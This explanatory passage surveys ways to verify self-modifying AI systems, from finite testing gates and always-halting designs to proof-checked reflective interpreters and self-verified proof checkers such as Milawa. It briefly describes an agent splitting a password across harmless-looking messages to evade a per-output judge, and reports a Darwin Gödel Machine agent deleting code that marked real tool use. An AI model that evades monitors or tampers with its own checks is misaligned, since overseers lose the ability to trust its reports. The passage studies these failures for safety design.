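Another of the theorems is about gates that test a system on finitely many inputs and accept it if it makes no mistakes. There is always a series of systems that behave perfectly on the inputs the gate tries at each stage and badly on others. This is a serious problem for testing, but the theorem does not apply to a gate that reads the code or checks a proof.

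Gumbau Mezquita's point that checking takes time is stronger. If a system starts using its new version before the gate has finished, nobody knows whether that version is safe until the check is done. Making the system wait solves this, but the delay may be a serious drawback.

*The Relativity of AGI* leaves the same gap when it argues that an agent cannot certify its successor's competence. The argument rules out only procedures that are both sound and complete, so an agent may still be able to certify some competent successors and reject all others.

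### Building only systems that halt

Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, which suggests restricting the programs that designers build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose starting from a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, none of which needs a separate check.

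They consider halting the most important property. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, for each input. Its inputs also have a fixed size, so one could run the network on every possible input and check each result with a "judge function", which determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Whether the network always behaves acceptably is therefore decidable, though inputs of only 100 bits already give about 10³⁰ cases to check.

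More practically, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge function on each output the system produces. If an output fails, the system returns a standard output known to be acceptable. In their example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If it might return a number above 1 or below 0, a final step can move the number to the nearest end of the range. This makes every result acceptable, so nobody has to predict what the network will do. The same idea protects files in the learning program example above.

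A system that always halts can run forever when placed in a loop. A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time until it produces a stop signal, which might never come, so developers set a maximum length. If another program calls the model repeatedly as an agent, that outer loop needs a limit too. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the agent into one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, so that experts can examine each one.

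Another proposed safeguard is a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. It is weaker than a counter because it only gives the agent a reason to stop. An agent that pursues its goals imperfectly, or whose training has given it different goals, may keep going anyway.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking a system on one finite computer isn't enough, because the system may later move to a different one. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether it holds in all finite structures, and hence on all finite computers. But a particular specification may still have a proof that covers every size. For example, a program that adds up a list of numbers one by one will always stop, which we can prove by induction on the list's length.

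Melo and colleagues say that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned with human values, but does not make the system aligned. They say the main difficulty in practice would be defining the judge function. Even a good judge function might miss harm if it examines outputs one at a time. For example, an agent could send someone a password in eight messages of one letter each, every one harmless by itself.

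### An interpreter that accepts only proved changes

A system can also be allowed to change something as basic as the meaning of its own programs, provided it supplies proofs. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), an invited paper at a leading conference on logic in computer science, describes a working example.

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. In a "reflective tower", one interpreter runs the user's program, a second interpreter runs the first, and so on upwards. Each interpreter's rules are data that the program below it can read and change. Researchers have built languages of this kind since the 1980s, but proving anything about them was very hard. The computer scientist Mitchell Wand showed that in one such language, two pieces of code are interchangeable only if they are identical except for variable names, so even replacing an expression with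 its value could change what a program does.

Amin adds a gate between each level and the next. Every proposed change must come with a proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning that every operation that worked before still gives the same result. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it because Lean checks the proof.

The language writes an operation before the things it applies to, so `(+ 1 2)` means 1 + 2. The expression `(2 3 4)` originally has no meaning, because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes a number multiply whatever follows it, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The change doesn't affect any operation that worked before, so `(+ 1 2)` is still 3. The proposal comes with a proof of this, and the gate accepts it.

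Another proposal doubles every numerical result. It would change the value of `(+ 1 2)` from 3 to 6, so it can't be proved to be a conservative extension, and the gate rejects it. *lean-emerald*, Amin's simplified version of the code, also runs both proposals with a gate that accepts everything. With that gate, `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 48 and `(+ 1 2)` to 6.

*lean-emerald* contains about 3,600 lines, including a proof that covers any series of accepted changes, however long. If a program runs successfully on the original tower and doesn't itself change the tower, it gives the same value after all the changes. Most of these changes may be ones that nobody had thought of when Amin wrote the proof. The system gives up the changes that it cannot prove to be conservative, but it can still make others, whereas Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion would require it to stop changing.

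In Amin's design, even the rule for accepting changes can change, but only if the gate one level up approves. Lean stays outside the tower of gates, where no program can alter it.

A companion project, *climber*, applies the same method to the simplest kind of self-improvement, adding an axiom. It starts with a very small theory, T₀, which has a symbol for "T₀ proves". A language model proposes new axioms, each with a proof that it is true, and Lean checks the proofs. If Lean finds an error, the model receives the error message and can try once more. In a typical run, the accepted axioms include the principle that if "not φ" is false, then φ is true.

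The project also includes a reflection principle for T₀, which Lean can confirm is true. With this principle as an axiom, the new theory proves that T₀ is consistent, and Lean verifies that T₀ cannot prove this itself. The Löbian obstacle does not arise because T₀ never has to check its successor. Lean, which is much stronger than either theory, does this from outside.

The example is less impressive than it sounds, because T₀ contains no arithmetic and has no rules for its provability symbol. It therefore fails to prove its own consistency for a much simpler reason than the one Gödel found. According to its own description, the project takes only a single step and covers just a simple logic of "if" and "false". The method could continue through stronger theories, but only as far as those that Lean can prove sound, and Lean cannot prove its own soundness.

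### Who checks the proof checker?

A gate that relies on proofs is only as reliable as its proof checker, so researchers have tried to verify proof checkers too. John Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* is about verifying a checker whose essential part has about 400 lines. The paper points out that verifying such a checker requires a logic stronger than the checker's own in at least some respect, because of Gödel's second theorem.

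In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's work to cover the rules for introducing definitions. They also produced a version of the checker in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, and proved that this version follows the rules of the logic. They worked in HOL, the logic the checker uses, so they needed an extra assumption. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar showed that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that condition. Fallenstein and Kumar later replaced the condition with a simpler axiom, but could not do without one.

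Milawa is the checker that comes closest to modifying itself. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes it in detail. Milawa starts with a simple proof checker that accepts only very small steps. It then replaces this checker in stages with more powerful ones, up to level 11, which can take large steps such as rewriting a whole formula. Before each replacement, the current checker must verify a proof that the next one is sound.

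This is the kind of change that a Gödel machine could not justify when it found a faster proof checker. Milawa can justify it by proving that whatever the new checker accepts also has a proof that the first checker would accept. That claim is weaker than saying whatever the new checker accepts is true. It concerns only how to turn one kind of proof into another, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. The new checkers save a great deal of work but prove no theorems that the first checker couldn't, so they are only as trustworthy as the first.

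To show that the first checker can be trusted, Davis and Myreen used a different proof checker, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700 lines of code follow the logic, and that the 8,200 lines of machine code that run it work correctly. Their final theorem is that Milawa will never claim to have proved a false statement. It still depends on several things that they did not prove:

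- HOL4 is sound.
- A further program of 200 lines, which reserves memory at the start, does its job.
- The processor behaves as their model of it predicts.

Incompleteness makes the first assumption necessary, because any proof of it would need another theory that someone has to trust. The third concerns the physical machine rather than logic. Davis and Myreen note that understanding what a machine will do requires physics, which is not an exact science. A faulty chip could make a correct checker accept a bad proof.

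### What the specification leaves out

Even if the gate, the checker and the processor all work perfectly, a proof shows only that a change meets the specification, which may not capture what the designers wanted. For example, if they wanted to protect the information in files, proving that a program never deletes a file would not be enough, because the program could still overwrite every file with zeros.

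Amin's condition has a similar gap. It protects everything the original interpreter did, including its mistakes. If the interpreter had started with a bug that made `(+ 2 2)` equal 5, the gate would reject the fix. The condition also doesn't require a change to be useful. Letting numbers multiply is harmless, but the proof doesn't show that anybody would want it. A designer could choose a different condition, but would have to check that one for gaps too.

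Nobody knows how to write a specification for many of the qualities people want in an AI system. We can state exactly what it means for a program to stay within a memory limit, but not what it means for its advice to be good. Developers therefore have to rely on tests and human judgement for these qualities, despite the weaknesses of tests.

A strict gate can still check the few properties that can be stated exactly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent removed the lines of code that marked real uses of a tool. A gate that compared those lines before and after each change would have rejected that agent without analyzing the rest of the program. It would not have shown whether the agents that kept the lines had stopped inventing results.
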